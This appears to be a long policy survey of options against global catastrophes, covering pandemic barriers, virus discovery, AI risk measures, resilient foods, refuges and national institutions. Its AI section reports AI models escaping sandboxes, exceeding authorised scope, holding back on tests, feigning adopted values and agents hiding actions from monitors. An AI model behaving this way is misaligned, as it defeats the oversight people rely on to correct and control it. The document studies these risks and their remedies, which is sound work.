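A health ministry planning for the most likely pandemics has good reason to concentrate on influenza and coronaviruses. Someone concerned with human extinction gives more weight to the rare cases in which existing vaccines fail, several pathogens spread at once, or an attacker has chosen one that has no treatment. A filter works in all of these cases. Speed also matters because, if infections doubled every three days without slowing, one case would become more than 8 billion within 100 days. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour and become immune, but even a vaccine ready in 100 days would need other measures to buy time.

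Several imperfect barriers can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average, and that masks, cleaner air and fewer contacts each independently cut transmission by a third. The average falls to 3 × (2/3)³, or about 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks. In practice the effects overlap, and people may relax one precaution because they trust another.

This reasoning helps explain why Rethink Priorities, in a 2023 list of projects drawn from about 300 ideas, put finding markets for technologies such as far-UVC and protective equipment among its five most promising. This project was the only one of the five about biology. The researchers spent no more than about an hour on each idea, so the choice is weak evidence by itself, but the argument behind it is sound for airborne pathogens.

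Barriers such as clean air and respirators don't protect against every biological threat. Cleaner air in offices would do little against a disease that spreads through food or insects, and nothing for crops. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, includes attacks on agriculture and materiel among the threats that states should address. The evidence for barriers also has large gaps, especially at home, where few people would wear a respirator all day. A survey of extreme cases should therefore rank barriers highly but still include vaccines, which offer the best prospect of returning to normal life.

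### Virus discovery

Virus discovery programmes collect samples from wild animals, look for unknown viruses, and sometimes test which ones could infect people. Between 2009 and 2020 the American aid agency USAID spent about $200 million on one such programme, PREDICT. In 2021 it began a $125 million successor, DEEP VZN, which was expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. USAID ended that programme early, in 2023.

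Supporters list virus discovery as protection because it could give vaccine developers a head start and show which contacts between people and animals are most dangerous. Collections of animal viruses have helped drug research. In 2017, scientists showed that remdesivir, later used to treat COVID-19, worked in the laboratory against bat coronaviruses as well as ones known to infect people.

The biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in 2018 that surveys of animal viruses cannot identify the next pandemic, because there are far too many such viruses and too few ever cause epidemics. They preferred to monitor people who live or work close to animals. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fears that a project that did identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic would also reveal it to anyone able to make it.

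These objections weaken each other. If discovery can't predict pandemics, it wastes money but adds little danger of deliberate misuse, whereas successful prediction increases both the benefit and the danger. Suppose a virus has a 1% chance each year of causing a natural pandemic, and identifying it in advance would prevent 10% of the deaths. Identification would do more harm than good if it raised the annual chance of a deliberate release by more than about 0.11 percentage points. The natural chance must be far below 1% for most individual viruses, so the acceptable increase would be proportionally smaller.

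The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a list should have separate entries for the parts of a discovery programme. Monitoring people for unusual infections has most of the public-health benefit and little of the added danger, and critics of prediction support it. Collecting animal samples carries some risk of accidental infection. The case for restriction is strongest for laboratory work to find out which unknown viruses could spread between people, and for publishing the results. The American policy of July 2026 doesn't clearly settle whether this work is restricted, because finding a dangerous virus is different from enhancing one. However, federally funded work in countries with weak oversight now needs its own risk assessment.

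## Options against catastrophe from advanced AI

Researchers fear several disasters from advanced AI. A terrorist could use it to design a weapon, an AI system could pursue unintended goals and escape human control, or governments could go to war over who builds it first. Proposals for preventing these disasters have multiplied since 2014, and many of the early ones are now rarely discussed.

### The list in 2014

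In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the proposals that existed in 2014 for responding to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The researchers they cited expected AGI within 20 to 100 years.

The first option on the list was to do nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this made sense only for someone confident that AGI was very remote, that it posed no major risk, that little useful work was possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. Two of the writers they cited came close to the last view. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected all four beliefs, and pointed out that people study asteroid defence even though an impact that threatens civilisation is unlikely in the next century.

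Other entries included review boards for risky research and an "AGI Nanny", an AI system somewhat more intelligent than people, which would police the world while they designed a better one. Some writers wanted to program AI systems with Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, or with laws written in a language that machines could follow. Others hoped to copy human minds onto computers so that people could keep up with AI.

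For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, enhancing human abilities, confining AGI, building systems that only answer questions, and giving systems goals that make them easier to control. For the long term, they had most hope for value learning, in which an AI system works out what people value.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were very sceptical of shaping an AI system's behaviour through rewards, because they expected it to give only crude control and to be reliable only in situations the developers had tested. That objection still stands, but training with rewards has since become developers' standard method.

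The other change concerns secrecy. Several writers cited in the survey thought AGI would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapon because it needed less infrastructure, though Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that advanced research usually takes investments large enough for others to detect. The most capable systems turned out to need huge data centres full of specialised chips. "Restrict hardware", a single entry in 2014, has since become a field of its own.

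The survey's summary table has no entry for testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, examining its internal workings, or monitoring it after release. All three are now central, and they require a working system to study, which nobody had in 2014.

### The MIT collection

A decade later, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) listed 831 mitigations extracted from only 13 documents. Most of the team work at the research group MIT FutureTech, and the list accompanies the group's database of risks, the AI Risk Repository. The paper defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which is close to what this report means by an intervention.

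The team looked for well-known public documents from 2023 to 2025 that contained a structured list of mitigations. They followed up the references in an initial set, searched for other work by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. The 13 documents include the International AI Safety Report, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California bill and a survey of AI experts. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 entries (45%).

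To create categories, the team extracted the mitigations from four documents and tried sorting them by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk concerned, and by whether the measure acts on technology or on people. A mixture of sorting by stage in the system's life and by technology or people fitted the most entries. The team then revised the categories three times, testing each version on a new document. They also tried using language models to extract mitigations, but the models sometimes invented, merged or left out entries, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion.

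| Category | Entries | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Disclosure of risks (44) |
| Technical and security measures | 101 | Engineering that constrains a model's behaviour (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | None |

There are 23 subcategories in all. The unclassified entries include "avoiding hype" and broad conditions such as a good safety culture.

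Only nine entries, about 1%, concern model alignment, the technical methods for making AI systems understand and follow human values and intentions. Alignment is the central problem for anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of entries doesn't show how important a measure is or how many developers use it. The number partly reflects how finely authors divide a subject. A management framework may split risk assessment into dozens of tasks but cover a whole field of alignment research in one line.

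The sample also explains some gaps. Its documents mostly address organisations that build or deploy powerful AI, so they offer fewer measures for regulators, buyers and the public. Four of the 13 don't connect their mitigations to particular risks. The team did not search systematically, consulted few outside experts, excluded documents in languages other than English and did not judge whether any measure works. On the project's web page, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative invites readers to suggest more documents and promises a revision.

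*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the collection for relying on published frameworks, and adds categories based on what organisations did after real AI incidents. This is a useful check on measures that seem good only in theory. But incident records can't show what would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, so they are more useful for adding measures to the collection than for removing them.

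### Work on the systems themselves

Sotala and Yampolskiy broadly agreed that more research into safe AI was the main solution, and many developers and safety researchers still put technical work first. Alignment training rewards a system for behaving as its developers intend. The main objection is that a system could behave well during training while keeping a different goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy described an AGI that would pretend to have adopted human values while people were teaching it. Supporters reply that training can be combined with other methods that catch some of its failures.

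One option is interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a system to find out why it behaves as it does and could reveal a hidden goal. Its methods explain only part of what happens inside a large system, so finding no problems is weak evidence of safety, though signs of a problem could still be a valuable warning. Some developers use interpretability in their safety assessments, but nobody can yet use it to certify that a system is safe.

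Evaluations test what a system can do and how it tends to behave. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the leading developers typically test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for abilities that could lead to a sudden loss of control. A test may miss an ability because the testers prompted the system poorly, or because the system recognised the test and held back. Developers can allow for this by treating the result as a minimum estimate of the system's abilities and adding a safety margin, though nobody knows how large the margin should be.

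Monitoring means watching a system while it works and stopping it if it does something dangerous. Even a poor monitor can be effective against repeated misbehaviour. If it has an independent 5% chance of noticing each harmful action, the chance that it misses 100 in a row is only about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply if a single flaw hides all 100 actions from the monitor.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported a flaw of this kind on 22 October 2026. They said that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) inside OpenAI could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

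Of the 2014 proposals, confinement is the one developers have the most practical experience with. They run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agents shouldn't be able to reach the outside world. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected confinement to help with systems of limited intelligence but not with superhuman ones. The 2026 events are consistent with that, and they suggest that confinement may start to fail with less capable systems than developers had assumed.

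### Company commitments and safety cases

A developer can promise not to train or release a system above a certain level of ability until suitable safeguards are in place. Several leading companies have published such policies. Critics object that a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic did so in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

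A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. Public commitments remain useful because outsiders can see when a company weakens them.

OpenAI's behaviour is evidence that a company will sometimes pause training or shelve a release without a legal order. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an escape in September. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new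 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In each case OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong and decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would put the burden of proof on the developer in advance. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would make such justifications compulsory. But a valid argument can still rest on a false assumption. Sotala and Yampolskiy made this point about mathematical proofs of safety, noting that attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, using methods the proofs did not cover. Outside reviewers can challenge the assumptions, but they have no agreed standard for how strong a safety case must be, and most safety cases remain voluntary.

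### Audits, liability and law

Outside auditors can check whether a company does what it promised. The main objection is that auditors see only what the company shows them, as the unverified fixes at OpenAI illustrate. One answer is to place auditors permanently inside the company, as some regulators do with banks.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Illinois requires audits by law. This is stronger than the accord because companies can't withdraw from it, but how well it works still depends on what auditors may inspect and what happens if a company fails an audit.

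Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, proposes stricter liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. But no company can pay for a global catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. That would help if such accidents come first, but no lawsuit would be possible after a catastrophe that came without warning.

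Regulators can act before an AI model causes harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including duties to assess and reduce the most serious risks. It can demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's code of practice for these models covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

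Sotala and Yampolskiy listed the usual objections to regulation: law lags behind technology, interest groups distort it, and developers who think the danger is exaggerated may follow only the letter of the rules. They still supported regulation, because governments have successfully regulated many other technologies and an arms race was one of the worst outcomes they could imagine. The Commission's powers are too new to show whether Sotala and Yampolskiy were right. A fine is also a weak deterrent if a company thinks winning the race is worth more than 3% of its turnover.

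### Control of computing hardware

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogues what governments would need to halt the development of superhuman AI. The catalogue centres on chips, which are easier to control than ideas because people can count them, and only a few dozen advanced factories make the ones that powerful AI needs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that advocates such a halt.

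The catalogue lists 35 interventions in six groups and grades each intervention's technological readiness. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means putting the intervention into practice would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Group | High | Medium | Low | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | 3 | 1 | 1 | Inspect data centres periodically |
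| Chip manufacturing | 2 | 2 | 1 | Shut down factories in a way others can verify |
| Monitoring of computing | 2 | 3 | 3 | Limit the computing power used to train a model |
| Other monitoring | 4 | 2 | 1 | Protect whistleblowers |
| Limits on the spread of AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | Restrict the open release of dangerous models |
| Research | 2 | 2 | 0 | Ban dangerous work on more efficient algorithms |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 8 | |

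Barnett and colleagues also marked which interventions would help restrict training new models, running existing ones, and adapting finished models through further training. For each of five plans, they then judged whether each intervention was required, possibly required or merely helpful. They chose the plans partly for variety and partly because few others were detailed enough to assess.

Two of the plans are original to the paper. In "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has done substantial harm, first dealing with the emergency and then monitoring computing worldwide. In the "Chip Production Moratorium", they halt production of new AI chips. *A Narrow Path* proposes national licensing and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes building limits on computing into the hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy*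 (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising AI.

Every plan needs substantial control over computing, and most depend on some interventions with low grades. The grades are the team's preliminary estimates. The team did not search systematically for interventions, so some may be missing. The grades also exclude political feasibility, so shutting down a chip factory is rated "high" because it is technically simple, although hardly any government would agree to it today.

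The measures that are most ready to use tend to be the least selective. Inspectors can count chips and close factories now, but the catalogue still rates the readiness of more selective tools "low". These include hardware features that would let an authority check what a chip is doing and permit harmless uses, and automated auditors that could watch developers without exposing their secrets. Governments that had to act this year could probably stop a great deal of computing but would find it much harder to stop only the dangerous part. Similarly, the catalogue rates outside evaluations "high" but rates defining the level of ability that should trigger a halt only "medium".

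The main objection to hardware controls is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If the requirement halves every year, a limit set at one-sixteenth of what a dangerous system needs would permit that system after four years. Barnett and colleagues therefore include restrictions on research, with surveillance of researchers and tracking of key personnel, which are much more intrusive than counting chips. A regulator could instead lower the limit every year, but would eventually have to restrict ordinary computers.

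Delay makes registering AI chips harder. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the stock of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. If it did, an authority that recorded every new chip from the start would have 90% of the total recorded after two years, even if it found none of the older chips. An authority that waited two years would start with ten times as many unrecorded chips. As of late 2026, no global register exists. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

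An appendix to the catalogue lists four emergency measures without grading them: tracking down an AI system that has escaped, stopping it from spreading, shutting it down by drastic means such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid, and building circuit breakers into markets, power networks and supply chains. A compiler looking for gaps could well start with response measures like these, because they are scarce elsewhere. The MIT collection has only 30 entries on responding to and recovering from incidents.

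### International agreements

An agreement between states could remove the fear that makes each of them hurry. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes an early proposal for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide when a technology was concerning, and states would then have to regulate or temporarily ban research on it.

The economist James Miller argued that most nations would break such a treaty because secret programmes would be so easy to run. He also feared that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner. The growth of data centres has weakened his first argument, since inspectors and satellites can find large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Another researcher in the survey, Carl Shulman, suggested that AI systems could act as inspectors, allowed to report violations but not to reveal other secrets, although both sides would first have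 to trust those systems.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

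Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. None of these aims would limit how powerful an AI system either country may build. An incident channel is worth having because it could stop an escaped system from being mistaken for an attack, but it would not slow the race between the two countries.

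### Slowing or halting development

A halt to advanced AI development would give researchers time to solve the technical problems before anyone builds a system too powerful to control. MIRI advocates one. In November 2026, U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari urged lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027". She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. Wang made the weaker demand that AI researchers depart from their default path.

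Opponents say that a halt would delay great benefits and give governments dangerous powers. Barnett and colleagues concede that some benefits would arrive later, and they describe their measures as a significant expansion of governmental authority. They reply that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. They also think people could keep many of the advantages of narrow AI systems. Their reply is persuasive if dangerous systems are close and control is hard, but someone who doubts either point has little reason to accept a halt.

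Another objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. This applies least to a chip moratorium, because rivals can easily check whether a factory is running. Barnett and colleagues suggest that one state could impose such a moratorium as a last resort.

No government has ordered a halt. Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though people had to be careful with it, and he has said he opposes any global regulation that would stifle it. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, this time without internet access, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its pauses show that it is practical for one company to stop for a while to fix a specific fault, but they are poor evidence about a worldwide halt, which would have to last for years and bind companies that had found no fault.

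### Why the list is unsettled

Options against catastrophe from AI need reranking more often than options against asteroids, because AI systems change within months and an option that deserves a high rank one year could deserve a low one the next. A limit on training, for example, is useful before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control who runs the system, and if someone had published the model, they might have to monitor home computers. Four of the five plans in MIRI's catalogue date from 2025, whereas the British document that supplied a fifth of the MIT collection dates from 2023. Compilers should therefore date every entry and record which systems its author had in mind.

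Authors also disagree about which failure to prevent. Chin examined six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He described each by seven characteristics, such as whether someone intends the harm, and matched measures to them. For example, checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse but not against an AI system that acts on its own. Alignment helps with the latter but doesn't prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully follows its user's intentions is dangerous if the user is a terrorist.

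An option that reduces one risk from advanced AI can increase another. Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres makes secret projects easier to detect, which helps against loss of control. It also makes it easier for a small group to seize the most powerful systems, and Barnett and colleagues count extreme concentration of power among the risks they want to avoid. Two compilers with the same evidence could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to recommend it.

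Finally, some options exclude others. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the engineer Joel Pitt argued for developing AGI openly, so that many people could examine it, while Barnett and colleagues want to restrict the release of powerful models. A government can try restriction first and openness later, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Goertzel and Pitt also saw a case for developing AGI early, while hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. A ban on training that let chip production continue would make progress more sudden when the ban ended, because a large stock of unused chips would be available. Deterrence can also conflict with security, since a threat to sabotage data centres works only while they remain vulnerable.

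A ranked list doesn't show these conflicts, so its top two entries may be impossible to combine. The grid by Barnett and colleagues shows them better because it lists interventions down the side and plans across the top. A reader can choose a plan and see what it requires, or look for measures that several plans share. Chip tracking is one such measure, so it is a good choice for someone who hasn't decided between the plans.

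## Indirect options that bear on several risks

A survey arranged by hazard has no obvious place for an option that helps a little against several hazards. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible measures into a table with a column for each of six hazards. Food stockpiles appear under nuclear war, but the supervolcano column has only a vague entry on "replacement resources", although an eruption could ruin harvests in much the same way. Willis and colleagues also identified four factors behind changes in the overall risk, none of which has a column: the pace of technology, the maturity of international governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards.

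The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* argues for preparing for these risks together, because different catastrophes often call for similar responses. Emergency food and refuges are direct options that can help in several catastrophes, whereas government institutions lower risk only by changing what other people do.

### Food without normal sunlight

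*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) cites models in which the most severe nuclear winter destroys about 90% of staple crops in its worst year. The world's food stocks would last about six months.

A nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption could block sunlight for years, though the size of a nuclear winter is very uncertain. Willis and colleagues estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions occur about once every 15,000 years, or a 0.7% chance per century, and found no credible way to prevent one. Smaller eruptions that still change the climate are more likely. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* cites forecasts of a more than 10% chance of one this century.

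The quickest response is to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuel. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% goes to biofuels and other uses. A chicken needs about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of food it provides, and cattle need more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that redirecting these crops, rationing food, managing stocks well and wasting less would raise the food available in a severe nuclear winter from 15% to 51% of what the world's population needs.

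One way to create an emergency food reserve requires only a change in the law. The corn that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 had enough calories for about 600 million people. American rules require fuel companies to use a fixed volume of biofuel even after a bad harvest. A clause suspending the requirement in an emergency would free corn for food without anyone having to stockpile it.

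The remaining 49% would have to come from new production. García Martínez and colleagues define a resilient food as one that can feed a large share of humanity, keep going when resources are scarce, and expand before stored food runs out. Their candidates include:

- crops moved to regions where they could still grow
- greenhouses
- seaweed
- cattle and sheep fed on grass and crop residues
- single-cell protein, which manufacturers make by growing microbes in tanks

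The condition about speed is the hardest to meet. In 2024 Florian Jehn and others modelled seaweed farming after a nuclear war and found that in 9 to 14 months it could reach the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, counting seaweed used for feed and fuel as well as food. Six months of food stocks would run out before then, so seaweed would help only if redirection and rationing had already made those stocks last longer.

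Farmers and companies already produce most of these foods, but nobody has tried to expand production of one this far in a few months. Researchers have grown crops in a chamber under simulated nuclear winter, which can show whether a plant survives the cold and dim light but not whether farmers could get the seed. Most of the other evidence comes from models, and García Martínez and colleagues say that rapid deployment trials still need to be done. Much of this evidence also comes from one organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods and employs García Martínez and two of his three co-authors. ALLFED reports that four of the ten most prolific authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are associated with it.

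All of these plans depend on trade. Argentina could feed almost four times its population in a severe nuclear winter if it stopped using crops for meat and fuel, but the surplus would help other countries only if shipping continued. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that the food trade system can absorb minor shocks but is vulnerable to major ones.

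Many of the plans also depend on industry. If a solar storm, a cyberattack or a severe pandemic shut down power and factories, the loss of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery would cut rice yields by 35% and corn yields by 48%, even in normal sunlight. Microbe tanks would also stop, so a country preparing for such a shutdown would need simpler methods.

Resilient food could save billions of lives. Its effect on existential risk is much less certain, because even a terrible famine would probably leave survivors who might rebuild.

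### Refuges

Turchin divides ways of surviving a catastrophe into resilience, hiding and escape. Most refuges are for hiding, and each type suits different disasters.

| Refuge | When it could matter | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Island | A pandemic, or a nuclear winter that is milder there | Imported fuel, medicines and spare parts |
| Bunker | A danger at the surface that passes before supplies run out | People must be inside in time |
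| Submarine | A sudden disaster on land while the crew is at sea | Food for only a few months, and a small crew |
| Space settlement | A disaster that reaches the whole Earth | Dependence on supplies from Earth |

Islands have the best record as refuges. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept ships out and had no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population. Isolation therefore works if it begins early enough. Large islands can also grow their own food. García Martínez and colleagues think Australia and New Zealand might feed their people in a severe nuclear winter without redirecting any crops. The Global Priorities Project was less optimistic, expecting survivors there to be in a very precarious position.

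Bunkers and submarines have to be occupied before the disaster. If a disease spreads for three weeks before anyone has symptoms, people who rush to a bunker at the first news may bring it with them. A safer design would keep a crew inside at all times and quarantine each replacement. Submarine crews already live this way, though they eventually have to come ashore for food. Turchin and Green outlined eight stages for turning submarines into refuges, costing from $1 million to $100 billion and taking 5 to 30 years. The cheaper stages are more likely to happen and would give protection sooner.

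A space settlement would have to make its own air, food and spare parts to survive without Earth. The International Space Station can't do this, so its crew would survive a disaster on the ground only until supplies ran out. Space settlement is therefore a poor option for the next few decades, though it may be valuable later.

Refuges matter most if a catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has written that extinction is much less likely than other global catastrophes, except perhaps in the case of advanced AI. But an AI system trying to kill people could look for them in bunkers, so refuges may help least in that case. They make more sense against engineered pandemics.

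### National institutions

In a national risk assessment, officials list the hazards a country faces, estimate how likely and harmful each one is, and compare them on a common scale. Ministers can then see which dangers lack a plan. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019) recommends better assessments as one of five kinds of reform. The other four are decision-making that accounts for the future, a view of extreme risks as a whole, better analysis of possible futures, and more scientific expertise in government. The centre thought that governments handled extreme risks badly because politicians focus on the short term and officials often lack technical knowledge or imagination.

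The University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks* describes a report with 59 options, all of them ways to understand the risks better. Later reports were to cover mitigation and response. The 59 options therefore come at the start of the causal path to lower risk.

Britain's pandemic plans were too narrow, even though its risk assessment had identified the right kind of danger. In 2019 the Cambridge researchers considered Britain ahead of other countries in assessing risks, and its government had long ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, and in 2024 the public inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

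The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill, which would have set up a committee of several agencies. The two officials turned to a research centre run by RAND, and Willis and colleagues' report appeared at the end of October 2024.

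Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall. For AI, they found too little evidence to say with confidence how much the risk would change. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) criticised the Act's criteria for choosing hazards as unclear.

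The assessment's five recommendations are to include such risks in risk management, fund research, expand international cooperation, write plans where the evidence is adequate, and adapt planning to uncertainty that research can't remove. Waiting for adequate evidence is sensible for asteroids but could delay plans for AI until it is too late. Planning for uncertainty partly addresses this problem, since a government can prepare for a loss of power or communications without knowing what would cause it.

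The published assessment fulfils only part of the law. According to Sundaram and Mani, the Act also requires national disaster planning to take these risks into account. A tested FEMA plan would be much better evidence of progress than a second assessment.

A permanent office could make sure that someone acts on the findings. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021) proposes an apolitical body for New Zealand and compares several ways to set one up. A minister would have more power than an independent body but might lose interest or be voted out at the next election. The Global Priorities Project warned that a weak office could do harm, because other departments might stop thinking about the future once the office was responsible for it.

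One indirect option is to appoint representatives for future generations, since those generations would lose most from extinction but can't vote. Wales has a commissioner for them, Finland a parliamentary committee, and Sweden has had a minister. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 and let the post lapse about five years later. The Global Priorities Project found little evidence of what such institutions achieve, and noted that they may concentrate on pollution or cultural heritage instead of existential risk.

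### International bodies, forecasts and training

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp found clusters of rules on weapons of mass destruction, climate change and pandemics, though they often doubted that the rules worked. They found more gaps than effective policy for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, catastrophic uses of AI and unknown risks. A compiler could use their map to look for missing treaties.

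A declaration is the easiest international step. The Global Priorities Project thought that a UN resolution on existential risk would probably have no noticeable direct effect, but that diplomats could cite it in later negotiations. In 2024 UN members adopted a similar document, the Declaration on Future Generations. Binding rules take longer. The protocol against blinding laser weapons came into force 12 years after a country first raised the subject, even though it covered a single weapon that few armies wanted.

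The Project also considered a UN office for existential risk, which could coordinate agencies and warn of new dangers. The office would need steady funding and a country willing to champion it. A more drastic idea was to make it a crime against humanity to expose everyone to a serious risk of extinction. The Project didn't recommend this, partly because important countries have not joined the International Criminal Court.

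Better forecasting could help every institution decide what to prepare for. Forecasters can learn from questions that are settled within a year or two, but no one can check a forecast of extinction that way. In a 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions put it at 1%. Forecasts are therefore more useful for near-term questions, such as whether a country will test a certain weapon.

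Training is a cheaper option. The Global Priorities Project taught a session on existential risk within an eight-week security course in Geneva, but it expected such teaching to change little unless officials could apply it in their daily work. For researchers, the largest gap is geographical. Sundaram and Mani found that American and British authors account for about 65% of the academic literature and African authors for about 1%. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted to these risks. Training people there could add knowledge the field lacks, such as how countries that import most of their food would cope with a collapse in trade.

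### A causal chain from assessment to survival

Suppose a government carries out a national risk assessment, hoping to reduce the existential risk from a loss of sunlight. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessment identifies the threat to food | 70% | 70% |
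| 2. A minister with the power to act takes it up | 50% | 35% |
| 3. The government adopts a plan to redirect crops and ration food | 40% | 14% |
| 4. Later governments fund, rehearse and keep the plan until disaster strikes | 30% | 4.2% |
| 5. Officials carry it out in time | 50% | 2.1% |
| 6. Feeding this country lets humanity recover when it otherwise would not | 20% | 0.42% |

The assessment would therefore reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from a loss of sunlight by about one part in 240. If that risk were one in a thousand this century, it would fall by about four in a million.

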